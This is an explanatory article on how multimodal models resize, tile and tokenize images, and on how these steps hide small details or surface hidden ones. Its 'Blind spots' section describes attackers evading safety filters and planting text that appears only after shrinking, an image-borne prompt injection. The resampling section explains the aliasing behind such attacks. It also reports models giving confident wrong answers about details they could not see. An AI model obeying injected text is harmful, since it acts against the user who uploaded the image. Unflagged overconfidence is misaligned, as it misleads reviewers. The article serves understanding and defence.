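# How Image Resizing, Tiling and Tokenization Create or Remove Safety-Relevant Blind Spots in Multimodal Models

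## How a multimodal model turns a picture into tokens

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Examples include Claude, Gemini, GPT-6 and many models with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen series. People use them to read documents and charts, to search satellite and security pictures, and to operate a computer from screenshots of its display. A language model takes in sequences of vectors (lists of numbers), so software first has to convert the picture into such a sequence. The steps between upload and the language model make up the *preprocessing pipeline*, and each vector it outputs is a *visual token*. The pipeline often shrinks the picture, sometimes cuts it into pieces, and always condenses small squares of pixels into single vectors. Any of these steps can remove a detail that a person would easily see. A step can also bring out something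 that a person looking at the original would not notice.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a user sends Qwen3.8-27B a 4000 by 3000 pixel photograph, a common size for a phone camera. The Qwen team has published the model's weights and image processor, so each step is easy to follow.

Software first decodes the compressed file into a grid with three colour values for each pixel, 36 million numbers in all. Some content can be lost at this stage. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers who send images to Claude, Claude uses only the first frame of an animation and receives no metadata, so a caption or location in the file's header never reaches the model.

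The processor then resizes the picture to fit the model's limits. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), a study of why models miss fine detail, reports that in two earlier Qwen versions the processor makes each side a multiple of the token size and keeps the total number of pixels between a minimum and a maximum. For Qwen3.8 the token size is 32 pixels. The photograph is within the pixel limits and comes out at 4000 by 3008, eight rows taller than before. The processor would shrink a much larger photograph, and some services would refuse it. Many other models would now cut the picture into *tiles*, large crops that they encode separately, but Qwen does not.

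The model next divides the image into *patches*, small squares that the encoder treats as units. Qwen3.8's patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so the photograph yields 250 × 188 = 47,000 of them. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3). A linear projection, or multiplication by a matrix learned in training, turns these values into a vector of 1,152 numbers. The vectors then pass through the *vision encoder*, here a 27-layer transformer. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from other patches' vectors, so the vector for a brown square comes to reflect whether the square is part of a dog or a door.

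After the last layer, a small network called the merger joins each 2 by 2 block of patches. immanuelpeter's *Qwen3.8-27B Vision*, a repackaging of the model's vision part, lists the sizes. Each block has four vectors of 1,152 numbers, or 4,608 numbers in total, and the merger maps these to one vector of 5,120, the width of the language model. The language model receives 11,750 visual tokens, along with the tokens of the user's question.

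In the usual design, the user's question plays no part in this process until the end. Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* because the encoder treats every region the same way, whatever the user wants to know. If the question is about a licence plate in one corner, the plate gets no more tokens than an equal area of sky.

The number of tokens follows from a short formula, which Thirukovalluru and colleagues also give. For an image or tile of height *H* and width *W*, with patches *P* pixels on a side and a merger that joins *D* by *D* patches, the count is

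**N = HW / (D²P²)**

The encoder receives HW/P² patches, and each token stands for D² of them. For a tile of 448 by 448 pixels with P = 14 and D = 2, each side holds 448/14 = 32 patches, so the tile has 32² = 1,024 patches, which merging reduces to 1,024/4 = 256 tokens. Each token then stands for a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Small design changes alter the token count. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models read long texts as images, calculates that an 896 by 896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 14-pixel patches, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which has 16-pixel patches.

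### Fixed-size, tiled and native-resolution designs

Designers have found three ways to bring pictures of all shapes to an encoder.

A *fixed-size* design resizes every image to the same dimensions. Google's open models Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 work this way. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), their encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into 4,096 patches, and averages each 4-by-4 block of patches into one token, which gives 256 tokens. An image of a postage stamp therefore gets as many tokens as an image of a city map. For the 12-megapixel photograph, the resized image has about 7% as many pixels as the original.

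In a *tiled* design, the processor resizes the image to fill a grid of tiles and the encoder handles each tile as a separate picture. *Granite Docling V2* (2026) describes a current example, a pair of models that convert scanned pages into structured text. The processor cuts a page into up to 32 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and, if there is more than one tile, adds an *overview*, a shrunken copy of the whole page. The larger model uses 256 tokens per tile, so a 32-tile page with its overview takes 8,448 tokens. The smaller model uses 64 per tile. The overview matters because, as Thirukovalluru and colleagues explain, patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder, so only the language model can combine information across tiles.

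The choice of grid can also change the shape of the picture. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* reports that InternVL3, another tiled model, picks the grid of at most 12 tiles whose proportions are closest to the image's and stretches the image to fit. The 4000 by 3000 photograph shrinks to 1792 by 1344 without distortion because its 4:3 shape matches a grid of four by three tiles. Under the same rule, a 16:9 screenshot has no matching grid and is stretched to 2:1.

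A *native-resolution* design encodes an image at or near its own size and lets the number of tokens vary, as Qwen3.8-27B did with the photograph above. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the series switched to native resolution with Qwen2-VL. The term is slightly misleading because every native-resolution service still sets a *token budget*, a maximum number of visual tokens per image.

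The budget exists because large images require a lot of computation. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its tokens, and because every token in a standard transformer attends to every other, each attention layer then makes sixteen times as many comparisons. Users also pay by the token. Anthropic estimates that on Claude Opus 5.5 a thousand images of 1000 by 1000 pixels cost about $5.18, and a thousand 4K images about $19.14 even after shrinking. Images also take up the space a model has for text. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8-27B has room for 262,144 tokens at its standard setting, which 23 such photographs would exceed without any text. A cap makes price and waiting time predictable, but it affects the images with the most detail to lose.

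### What the main services did to a 12-megapixel photo in November 2026

The caps vary widely between vendors. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, collected the rules for seven models from four vendors and applied them to a 4000 by 3000 photo. The table shows their results. The token counts for Claude, OpenAI and Qwen can be calculated from the rules.

| Service and models | Setting | Rule | Image the model receives | Tokens |
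|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5) | native (default) | long side at most 2,576 px, at most 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 4,740 |
| | standard | long side at most 1,568 px, at most 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 1,564 |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash) | low | at most 280 tokens | long side about 1,300 px | 266 |
| | medium | at most 560 tokens | long side about 1,700 px | 540 |
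| | high (same as default) | at most 1,120 tokens | long side about 2,300 px | 1,064 |
| | ultra high | at most 2,240 tokens | long side about 3,400 px | 2,160 |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol) | auto (default) | full size, rejection above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | 14,100 (11,750 patches) |
| | high | at most 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 2,942 (2,451 patches) |
| Qwen (Qwen3.8-27B) | host's default | at most 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | 11,750 |

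At default settings, Claude received 31% of the photo's pixels, while OpenAI's models and Qwen received all of them. Vohra and Xu checked the rules against the token counts the services reported, and the counts matched for every test image that a service accepted.

The vendors' documentation mostly agrees with the table. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code for Claude's resizing rule, which reduces a 4000 by 3000 image to 2212 by 1659, exactly as in the table. The token limit determines this size, as it does for nearly all photos. A picture one pixel wider would need 80 columns and 60 rows of tokens, or 4,800, which is over the limit. Claude then pads the right and bottom edges with empty pixels up to a multiple of 28. The "standard" row shows the limit for models before Claude 4.7, which Vohra and Xu imposed on the newer models for comparison.

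Google's *Media resolution* confirms the four token budgets for Gemini 3 and 4, and the default of 1,120, but gives no sizes in pixels. So the pixel figures in the table are estimates, which Vohra and Xu inferred from the smallest text Gemini 3.8 Flash could read on canvases of different sizes. They warn that the estimates may be too high.

Vohra and Xu measured the two models in the table, which OpenAI's guide to image inputs doesn't cover, and found the same behaviour that the guide describes for GPT-6 Astra. By default, the models keep an image at full size and reject it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An 8K photo (7680 by 4320) needs 32,400 patches, so they reject it. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a similar example of a 6000 by 6000 image, which needs 35,344 patches at full size but fits at the "high" setting, which shrinks it to 2,500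 patches.

Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* lists a limit of 16 million pixels for most Qwen models and a token count of one for each 32 by 32 pixels, plus two. The page dates from April 2026, before Qwen3.8 came out, but its limit agrees with the newer one of 16,384 tokens, which comes to 16.8 million pixels at that token size.

These rules change often, even within one company. The OpenAI guide still lists GPT-5.1, which uses an older, tiled scheme. That scheme fits the image into a 2048-pixel square, shrinks its shorter side to 768 pixels, and charges for each 512-pixel tile. Our photograph would shrink to 1024 by 768 pixels, about a fifteenth of the pixels GPT-6.1 Sol receives. Google made a similar change. An earlier version of its guide gives Gemini 2.5 a default of 256 tokens plus a "Pan & Scan" mode, while Gemini 3 has a single token budget for each image.

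The services also differ in whether they report that an image is too large. A service that rejects the image returns an error message. By default, Claude shrinks an oversized image without notice, but it rejects one with a side over 8,000 pixels, and developers can request an error instead of any shrinking. A user who does not know the rule cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the resizing.

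### Blind spots and three consequences for safety

A *blind spot* is image content that a person can perceive but that a given pipeline fails to pass to the model in usable form. The same model can therefore have a blind spot for an object in one pipeline and not in another. Vohra and Xu describe a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8000 by 6000 pixels. If a user sends the whole photo to Claude, the car arrives about 6 pixels wide and falls in a blind spot. If the user first crops the parking lot to a size within Claude's limits, the car stays 20 pixels wide and the blind spot is removed.

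The most common consequence is an *honest miss*, in which the model fails to report a crack in a weld or a small warning label in an unaltered image because the detail was lost in processing. The harm depends on how the model is used and on whether it flags the uncertainty or answers anyway.

*Evasion* requires an adversary, or at least someone whose harmful image happens to benefit from a blind spot. Many services run content through a *safety filter*, a separate model that classifies it as allowed or not, before it reaches the main model or other users. The filter has its own pipeline and its own blind spots. If harmful content falls into one of them, the filter passes an image that it would otherwise have stopped.

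Resizing can also have the opposite effect, so that content reaches the model but not the person. Resizing computes new pixels from old ones, and an attacker who knows the rule can design an image that looks harmless at full size but shows readable text once the service has shrunk it. If the model treats the text as an instruction, this is an *image-borne prompt injection*, and the user who uploaded the picture has no reason to suspect it. Vohra and Xu cite a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits that such scaling attacks worked against production systems. The blind spot here is the person's, but it has the same cause, because the model processes a different image from the one the person sees.

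### Destroyed information and unused information

When a model misses something in an image, the pipeline may have destroyed the information, or the information may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. The answer looks the same in both cases, but destroyed information can be replaced only by a new and better view of the image, while unused information requires a change in how the model processes what it already has.

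Shrinking an image destroys information because many different originals become the same small picture, and no later step can recover which one it was. In Vohra and Xu's reading test, none of the seven models read any printed code correctly once the codes had shrunk to less than half the size that model needed.

The encoder's losses are harder to classify. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) used a linear decoder to reconstruct patterns of stripes from the output of Qwen3.8's encoder. Right after the patch projection, the decoder recovered even the finest stripes the pixels could hold, 16 per token. After the full encoder, reconstruction fell below the team's threshold (half the variance explained) at 0.77 stripes per token, or one stripe about every 42 pixels. Fine stripes in opposite positions produced nearly identical tokens. Those tokens still differed slightly, however, and a more powerful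 decoder might recover more, so the fine detail is better described as attenuated than destroyed.

Enlarging an image can separate some of the cases because it adds no information. If a model answers wrongly at the original size and correctly after enlargement, the original pixels must have held the evidence. *ResVision* gives the example of a shoe with four white stripes. At native size, the stripes spanned two tokens and the model counted three stripes. When the image was enlarged four times, they spanned eight tokens and the model counted four. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) turned this into a general test by enlarging benchmark images, or placing them unaltered on a larger white canvas, and recording the share of wrong answers that became right. Some answers will become right by chance, so this share somewhat overstates the effect. The paper distinguishes three problems: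 information lost in downsizing, artifacts of where the patch boundaries fall, and "attention dilution", in which the language model spreads its attention over too many uninformative tokens.

More direct evidence of unused information comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. The AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 clear shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A probe read the number of shapes from the encoder's tokens with 100% accuracy. Given the same tokens, the language model scored 93% to 100% when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% when the numbers were equal, and zero when there were more shapes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap with charts. In each of three models, probes on the vision encoder located every data point, while probes on the language model's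 layers did worse.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated what share of a model's wrong answers occur even though its visual tokens carry evidence for the right one. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the visual tokens carried evidence of the object and of the correct attribute. By this estimate, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

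A probe can be wrong in both directions, so the team also derived bounds. Write μ for the true share of errors with the evidence present. To learn how often the probe finds nothing when there is little to find, the team ran it on versions of the images that make the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it. Under the assumption that this rate is a cautious stand-in for the rate on images that truly lack the evidence,

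**μ ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (the same share after blurring)**

For example, if the probe found nothing in 20% of errors and in 80% of the blurred versions, the evidence would have been present in at least 75% of the errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The results of an intervention were consistent with these estimates. When Veikherman and colleagues raised the models' attention to the right object, they corrected errors at twice the rate where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

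*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how models compare two images, cautions that a probe's accuracy means little without control tasks and can overstate the information available to a model. The counting result may have this problem, since a classifier trained on one fixed strip might succeed by detecting how full the strip is. Veikherman and colleagues' bounds are less vulnerable to this objection, but their questions concern objects that annotators could label by colour and shape in ordinary photographs, and both of their models are small and old by late-2026 standards. The 84% figure should not be applied to six-pixel cars, because resizing may have left no usable information about them.

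This distinction matters for safety because no prompt can recover hidden text that resizing removed, as long as the pipeline stays the same. But if the text is present in the tokens and the model merely failed to act on it in a test, the model may still act on it when asked a different question, or after its language model is retrained with the same encoder.

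## Small details lost when an image is shrunk

When a service shrinks an image, everything in it shrinks by the same factor. A building 2,000 pixels wide is still easy to recognize at 550, but a car 20 pixels wide shrinks to five or six. A model can therefore describe a scene correctly and still miss the object the user asked about. Anyone who knows a service's size limits can calculate how many pixels a detail will keep, but it takes experiments to find out how many the model needs, and the answer varies with the task.

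### Calculating the surviving size

Services limit the length of an image's longer side, the number of tokens, or both. Write *W* and *H* for the image's width and height, *L* for the long-side limit, *B* for the token budget and *T* for the side of the square that one token covers, all in pixels except *B*. The service then multiplies each side by roughly

**s = min(1, L / max(W, H), T × √(B / (W × H)))**

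The value 1 applies to images that already fit. The square-root term comes from the area, because *B* tokens cover at most *B* × *T*² pixels and multiplying each side by *s* multiplies the area by *s*². The smallest of these values is *s*, and a detail *m* pixels wide is *s* × *m* pixels wide after resizing.

When an 8000 by 6000 drone photo is sent to Claude, resizing shrinks a 20-pixel-wide car to about 5.5 pixels. The long-side limit of 2,576 pixels alone would scale the photo by 2,576/8,000 = 0.32 and leave the car 6.4 pixels wide. The token limit is stricter, because 4,784 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels cover only about 3.75 million pixels and the photo has 48 million. That reduces the factor to √(3.75/48) = 0.28 and the car to 5.6 pixels. Rounding to whole tokens shrinks the photo slightly further, to 2212 by 1659 pixels, and the car to 5.5 pixels, about a fifth of a token's width. A square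 detail of that width fills about 4% of its token's area.

Claude's token limit determines how far an image is shrunk if it is squarer than about 16:9, and the long-side limit does so for longer images, such as panoramas. An image can exceed the token limit even when neither side is too long. Anthropic gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Both sides are within the 1,568 pixels that older Claude models allow, but the page needs 2,145 tokens, so those models receive it at 924 by 1307. Users cannot do this calculation for PDF files, because Anthropic converts the pages to images at sizes users do not control.

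The same car would be about 12 pixels wide in the image Qwen3.8-27B receives and 4.6 pixels wide at OpenAI's "high" setting. OpenAI's default setting would reject the photo.

*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) points out that doubling the token budget makes a detail at most 41% wider, because the extra tokens have to cover two dimensions. When Claude's budget tripled from 1,568 to 4,784 tokens, details in a large photo became 1.74 times as wide. The paper measures details in tokens instead of pixels, which removes *T* from the formula and leaves *m* × √(*B* / (*W* × *H*)). In one example, an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels is shrunk to fit 2,500 tokens, and its 74-pixel symbols are then 0.4 tokens wide.

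### An eye exam for seven models

Vohra and Xu built a test much like an optometrist's letter chart to find out how small a detail can be before a model fails to read it. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, against a plain grey background. The characters come from a set of 22 that leaves out look-alikes such as O and 0, so the chance of guessing a whole code is about one in five million. A thick red ring makes the label easy to find, so that the difficulty is in reading the code.

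The codes come in ten sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels tall, on four backgrounds from 1024 by 768 to 8000 by 6000 pixels. Each combination has 20 codes, so most models read 800 images per setting. Vohra and Xu fitted a curve to the share of codes read exactly and defined the *readable size* as the letter height at which a model reads half of them. The table gives this size in pixels of the original image.

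| Model and setting | 1024 px wide | 2048 px | 4096 px | 8000 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native (default) | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native (default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
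| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, auto (default) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest background, every model could read letters of 6 pixels or less. On the largest, the models that accepted the image needed letters roughly three to six times as tall. For an 8K photo (7680 by 4320 pixels), Vohra and Xu predict that models at default settings would need letters 10 to 13 pixels tall, except for OpenAI's models, which reject the image. They consider 16-pixel text small but normal, so a person could easily read most of the text that models start to miss at this image size.

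If shrinking is the whole explanation, a letter should become unreadable at the same received size (its size after resizing), whatever image it started in. Haiku comes close to this. Multiplying its readable sizes by Claude's resizing factor gives 3.9 to 4.8 received pixels, or about a seventh of a token, for every background and both settings. Vohra and Xu formally tested whether letter height in tokens predicted the reads better than height in original pixels, and whether the readable sizes in tokens agreed across backgrounds to within 25%. Height in tokens was the better predictor wherever a service shrank images. Only Haiku (at both settings) and Luna at "high" also met the 25% criterion. Sonnet and Sol missed it, with differences of 25% to 40%. These results are fragile because some change with a technical choice in fitting the curves.

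Comparing Claude's two settings tests the effect of resizing more directly. On the largest background, the native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one, so the readable size should differ by the same ratio. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4096-pixel background, both ratios were about 1.55, so resizing explains most of what Claude can read, but not all of it.

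Qwen is a clearer exception. The service that hosts it does not shrink the three smaller backgrounds, yet the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them, so something other than lost pixels must be responsible. One possible cause is the attention dilution that Schild and de Melo describe, since a larger background adds thousands of blank tokens around the same label. The eye exam cannot confirm this.

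### Why Gemini reads more than its token count suggests

At the "high" setting, Gemini turns every 4:3 image into a grid of 38 by 28 tokens, whatever its size, so one token spans about 27 original pixels per side on the smallest background and 210 on the largest. Between those two backgrounds, the smallest letter size Gemini 3.8 Flash could read tripled, from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels. It would have grown almost eightfold if a letter had to cover a fixed fraction of a token to be readable.

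Vohra and Xu found that a simpler rule fits Flash. The model behaves as if Google shrinks large images to a fixed long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the "high" setting, leaves smaller ones unchanged, and then encodes the result into the fixed grid. For large images, each token would then cover a square 60 to 70 pixels wide in the resized image, compared with 28 for Claude. The 20-pixel car would be about 6 pixels wide after resizing, similar to its width for Claude, although Gemini uses less than a quarter as many tokens for the photo. Flash-Lite does not follow this rule on small images, so the estimate is useful but uncertain.

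The token count still matters for other tasks. Shi and colleagues gave models a picture of a target and asked them to locate every copy in an image. When they raised Gemini 3.8's token budget without changing the image, the share of 8-pixel targets it found rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then 0.71. Finding several small objects among similar ones seems to need more tokens than reading one code inside a red ring.

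### Limits that remain at full size

Models can miss small details even in images that haven't been shrunk. *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) measured this with images of 448 by 448 pixels, which are small enough that the main services leave them at full size. Its benchmark, FineSightBench, has targets from 4 to 48 pixels across. For some questions, the model only has to identify a letter, shape or object. For others, it has to count several targets, put them in order or describe their positions.

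Recognition improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then levelled off. Counting and ordering stayed unreliable even for larger targets, so a model may still reason incorrectly about a detail that is big enough to recognize. The patch size does not directly set the limit on recognition. Li and colleagues note that the encoder receives every pixel of a patch, so a model could in principle respond to a single pixel.

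A detail large enough for one question can be far too small for another. The eye exam's 4 to 6 pixels is the size at which a model is right half the time on sharp black text in a marked place, while the 12 pixels from Li and colleagues is the size beyond which recognition stops improving, for a wider range of targets. Shi and colleagues also used the half-right standard but made models search for their targets, and found thresholds from below 0.3 tokens to 1.28 tokens depending on the model.

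As a rough example, suppose Claude can reliably recognize an object only if it is at least 12 pixels wide in the image Claude receives. In an 8000 by 6000 photo, the object would have to be about 43 pixels wide before shrinking. A 20-pixel car would be much too small, even though letters 20 pixels high would be easy to read in the original photo.

### What models answer when a detail is lost

A lost detail does less harm if the model reports that it cannot see it. In the eye exam, models usually did so and rarely claimed to read text that had been lost. Vohra and Xu examined replies about codes received at under half the size the model needed. They counted a reply as confident if the model either said it could read the code or rated its certainty at 70 or higher out of 100. Five of the seven models gave confident replies in at most 14% of cases. Sonnet and Sol did so in 98%, but all of those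 replies stated with high confidence that the code was unreadable.

The results for photographs were less reassuring. Vohra and Xu took 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects from three public benchmarks and added one option to each: "The image does not show enough detail to tell." They sent each photo both whole and as a set of tiles cut from the original. They then selected the questions that a model answered correctly from the tiles but not from the whole photo. For these questions, the original contained the answer, so the necessary detail was probably lost when the photo was sent whole. The table shows how the models answered these questions. The middle column is calculated by subtraction.

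| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Claude and Gemini were about equally likely to respond that they could not tell. When they gave an answer, Claude usually reported low confidence and Gemini never did. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence answers would catch most of Claude's errors in this group and none of Gemini's. OpenAI's models cannot be compared in the same way because the service rejected the photos in most of their cases.

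Vohra and Xu attribute the contrast with the printed codes mainly to the format, since a code has to be exactly right while a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. Many practical questions, such as whether a gate is open or what colour a vehicle is, are closer to multiple choice. They also rarely include an explicit option to decline, so models may admit uncertainty less often in ordinary use than they did in the study.

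The selection of cases is imperfect. Some answers change by chance, and 8 to 37 per model went from right with the whole photo to wrong with tiles, compared with a net gain of about 70 to 90 correct answers for each Claude and Gemini model. Claude also received 304 of the 601 photos at full size, and tiles helped with those too, so in those cases the model had failed to use information it already had. The percentages therefore describe confidence about missed details in general, not only those that shrinking erased. They also come from small and mid-sized models at a low reasoning setting, and a stated confidence of 70 may not mean the same thing for different vendors.

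### Satellite and security images

Satellite and aerial images are the most vulnerable to losing small details, because they are very large and the objects of interest are often tiny. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Dang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of images averaging 8,700 by 8,065 pixels. Claude doesn't accept an image of that size, and neither does OpenAI's default setting, so an analyst has to shrink it or cut it up first. Shrinking it to fit Claude's token budget reduces a 20-pixel vehicle to 4.6 pixels. In the largest image, which is 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, the vehicle would shrink to 1.4 pixels.

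Dang and colleagues tested fourteen models, and all of them did poorly. Besides missing objects, the models tended to report a positive count even when the correct answer was zero. In a search for vehicles or damaged buildings, lost detail could therefore cause both missed objects and false alarms.

Good scores on older tests are weak evidence that a model can see small objects. On one earlier benchmark of very large satellite images, Dang and colleagues found that a text-only model answered 51.6% of the reasoning questions correctly without the images, while GPT-4o answered 45.2% correctly with them.

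Resizing is less of a problem for security cameras. A full-HD frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels fits within the limits of current Claude models and isn't resized, while a 4K frame is shrunk to two-thirds of its width. Vohra and Xu's results are consistent with this. For Claude and Gemini, tiles added 14 to 21 percentage points on remote-sensing questions but only 2 to 11 on monitoring questions. However, they used still photos, and a video system that shrinks its frames further to save tokens could lose much more detail.

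### Medical images

The clearest medical evidence that shrinking an image does the most harm to small findings comes from specialized detectors, not language models. *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection* (Buyukdemirci and Saritas, 2026) trained 18 detectors to find masses in mammograms at six sizes, from 512 by 416 to 1600 by 1280 pixels. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed masses and false alarms. From the lowest to the highest resolution, the median score rose from 0.626 to 0.660. For the smallest third of masses it rose from 0.367 to 0.441, about twice the overall gain, while for medium-sized masses it barely rose. An average over all patients would hide most of the effect on small masses.

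*The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) shows that shrinking images can also reduce accuracy when little useful detail is lost. Chen, Burgess and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL 2B, a small open model, on several tasks, including classifying cervical cell samples for cancerous and pre-cancerous lesions. When trained and tested on full-size images, the model was right 98.5% of the time. When trained and tested on reduced images, it still reached 96.4%, so the lost detail lowered accuracy by only about two points. But the model trained on full-size images scored just 80.8% on reduced ones, because it had not learned to read the remaining information at that size.

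When the model had to identify cell lines under a microscope, the same mismatch cut accuracy from 97.2% to 48.5%. Training on a mixture of full-size and reduced images raised the 48.5% to 78.6%, and three other open models showed the same pattern. A hospital that tests a model on full-size images and then runs it behind software that shrinks them could therefore see a much larger drop in accuracy than the surviving-size calculation suggests.

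Overconfidence also appears in medical imaging. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on medical images degraded with noise, blur, reduced resolution and other faults. It measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer over ten attempts. As image quality got worse, accuracy fell but confidence did not fall with it, so the gap between them widened. The average loss of accuracy was modest, at about three percentage points, but it is still a concern because three radiologists had set the severity so that a diagnosis remained possible and had removed images in which the relevant features were gone.

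None of these medical studies measured how a commercial service's resizing affects diagnosis. Buyukdemirci and Saritas used detectors, Chen and colleagues trained small open models, and Liu and colleagues degraded the images themselves. Vohra and Xu tested commercial services, but not on medical or radar images. Anthropic warns that Claude is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CT or MRI, but people can still upload them. By default, the service shrinks oversized scans without telling the user.

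## Images whose content changes under resampling

Shrinking an image can also add content to it. Software shrinks an image by *resampling* it, which means computing each new pixel from some of the old ones. Some methods use only a small fraction of the old pixels. If those pixels differ from their surroundings, by accident or because someone altered them, the small image can show something that a person would not notice in the large one.

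### Sampling and aliasing

Suppose a lamp flashes once a second. Someone who looks at it exactly once a second will see it always lit or always dark, depending on when they start. Each observation is accurate, but together they suggest a steady lamp. This effect, in which a rapid pattern looks like a slower or constant one because the samples are too far apart, is *aliasing*. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the minimum sampling rate that avoids it:

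**sampling rate ≥ 2 × highest frequency in the signal**

A row of pixels is a signal in which brightness varies over distance instead of time. When software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel for every four along each side, so the small image can represent only patterns that repeat every eight original pixels or more. Finer patterns turn into false patterns unless the software smooths them out first.

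A row in which every fourth pixel is black (value 0) and the rest are white (255) looks light grey from a normal distance. *Nearest-neighbour* resampling shrinks the row by copying one pixel from each group of four. The result is solid black if the copied pixels are the black ones, and solid white if the sampling points lie one pixel further along. Averaging each group instead gives (0 + 255 + 255 + 255)/4, or about 191, which is the light grey a person sees.

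The effect is stronger in two dimensions. If one pixel in each 4×4 block is black, the image is 94% white, yet nearest-neighbour resampling can turn it solid black. Averaging each block gives a pixel value of 239, which is almost white.

Aliasing also affects untampered pictures. When an image is shrunk fourfold with nearest-neighbour sampling, a vertical wire one pixel wide against a white sky has a three in four chance of vanishing. Averaging always keeps the wire, but at a quarter of its original contrast. Fences and woven fabrics can produce wavy bands that appear only in the smaller image.

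### Which pixels each method uses

Resampling software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels inside a window called a *kernel*. The nearest-neighbour kernel is one pixel wide. The standard *bilinear* kernel is two pixels wide in each direction and gives closer pixels more weight. The *bicubic* kernel is four pixels wide and gives the outer pixels small or negative weights, which keeps edges sharp. *Area* resampling gives equal weight to all the pixels that the new pixel replaces.

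Two- and four-pixel kernels work well for enlarging an image, where the sampling points are closer together than the original pixels. When an image shrinks, the points are farther apart, and a kernel of fixed width misses some of the pixels between them. A library can include those pixels by widening the kernel in proportion to the reduction. This is a form of *anti-aliasing*, because averaging over more pixels smooths out patterns too fine for the smaller image to show.

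In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) inspected the source code of three widely used libraries. Pillow widened its kernels for every method except nearest-neighbour, while OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic kernels at a fixed width. Based on their findings, the table gives the kernel widths for a fourfold reduction and the calculated result for the striped row.

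| Method | Kernel width, OpenCV and TensorFlow | Striped row becomes | Kernel width, Pillow | Striped row becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 pixel | black or white | 1 pixel | black or white |
| Bilinear | 2 pixels | anything from black to white | 8 pixels | light grey (191) |
| Bicubic | 4 pixels | anything from black to white | 16 pixels | light grey (191) |
| Area | 4 pixels | light grey (191) | 4 pixels | light grey (191) |

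Two programs that both use "bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different images from the same file. Libraries differ partly because anti-aliasing has drawbacks. Reading every pixel takes longer, which matters in real-time systems, and averaging them equally can blur structure that a model needs to recognize an object. The inspected library versions date from about 2019, and later releases may behave differently.

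Quiring and colleagues also derived a limit on the share of original pixels that can affect the result. If the image shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the kernel is σ pixels wide, that share *r* satisfies

**r ≤ (σ / β)²**

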